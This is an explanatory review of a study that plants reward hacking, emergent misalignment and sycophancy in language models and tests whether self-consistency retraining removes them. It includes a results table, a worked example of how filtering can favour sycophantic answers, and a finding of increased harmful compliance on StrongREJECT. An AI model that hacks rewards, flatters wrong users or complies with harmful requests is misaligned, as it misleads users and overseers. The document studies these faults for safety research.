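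Suppose half of a model's replies score high, and 60% of those are sycophantic, meaning they agree with a user who is wrong, compared with 40% of the low-scoring replies. A random reply is sycophantic half the time. With four candidates, there is a 94% chance that at least one scores high, so choosing a high-scoring reply whenever there is one gives a sycophantic reply about 59% of the time. More candidates can bring this close to 60% but never above it. The polished timetable selected from a judge's top marks is the extreme case, where every top-scoring reply is faulty.

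In the experiments, the scores were mostly too weakly related to the faults for this to matter much. In one typical case, the share of faulty answers varied only between 47% and 56% across the range of scores, so choosing by score could have shifted the share among the chosen answers by only a few points. When the researchers varied the number of candidates for three of the methods on the reward-hacking task, a single candidate, with no selection, worked best or nearly best each time. The proposition also covers only the chosen answers, not the trained model, which may change by more or less than its training data suggests.

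### Retraining without any selection

To find out how much the consistency methods added, Africa and Mani also fine-tuned faulty models on the models' own answers, one per question, without scoring or filtering them. They ran this 20 times for each fault. The table compares the average change with the results of the other five methods that train on the model's own answers.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
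|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Highest probability | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| Separate ranking model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Agreement across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Revised draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
| Self-scored answer | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |

Retraining alone reduced reward hacking more than three of the five methods did. Much of the apparent benefit of consistency therefore seems to come from fine-tuning a model on its own answers, which changes the kind of text it trains on. However, the separate ranking model and the revised drafts reduced reward hacking much more than retraining alone did, so fine-tuning does not explain all of the benefit.

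By contrast, average sycophancy hardly changed with retraining alone but rose with four of the five other methods. When the researchers matched runs by model and random seed, only the format filter increased sycophancy significantly more than plain retraining, by 7.2 points ($p = 0.042$). This evidence is weak because the increase would not be significant after a correction for testing several methods.

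A filter that removes inconsistent answers could plausibly make a model's training data worse. Suppose 60% of the model's answers are sycophantic and the other 40% are honest corrections. If 90% of the sycophantic answers stay the same across formats, because agreeing is easy to repeat, but only 60% of the corrections do, perhaps because the working differs each time, then 69% of the answers that pass the filter are sycophantic.

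Sycophancy still increased in 18 of 20 runs when a separate reward model chose the answers, although by only 1.5 points on average.

### How far do these findings extend?

The starting model made a large difference. Across the five methods that train on a model's own answers, average sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained before the researchers planted the fault. It fell by 0.2 points in the version that was already instruction-tuned. A developer who starts with a post-trained model may therefore see a much smaller increase than the overall average suggests.

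Model size also mattered. At 70 billion parameters, all ten runs increased reward hacking, by an average of 23 points, and reduced emergent misalignment. These runs covered only two models with one seed each, so they mainly show that results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

The researchers planted every fault by fine-tuning on a few dozen or a few thousand examples, and such faults may be easier to remove than ones that develop over a full training run. The reported significance levels also assume that the runs are independent, but many share a base model, so the levels probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

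Language models also judged many of the outcomes. For sycophancy, GPT-4o had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply agreed with the user, which is a fairly easy check. For emergent misalignment, it had to rate how well a reply matched human values from 0 to 100, and ratings below 30 counted as misaligned. If retraining made the replies sound more conventional, the ratings could improve more than the behaviour did.

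The average score on StrongREJECT, a general safety benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. The main text describes the rise as greater compliance with these requests, but a passage in the appendix describes it as an improvement in safety. The main text is probably right, because the benchmark gives higher scores to harmful compliance. If so, the training reduced some of the planted faults but also made the models slightly more willing to help with harmful requests.
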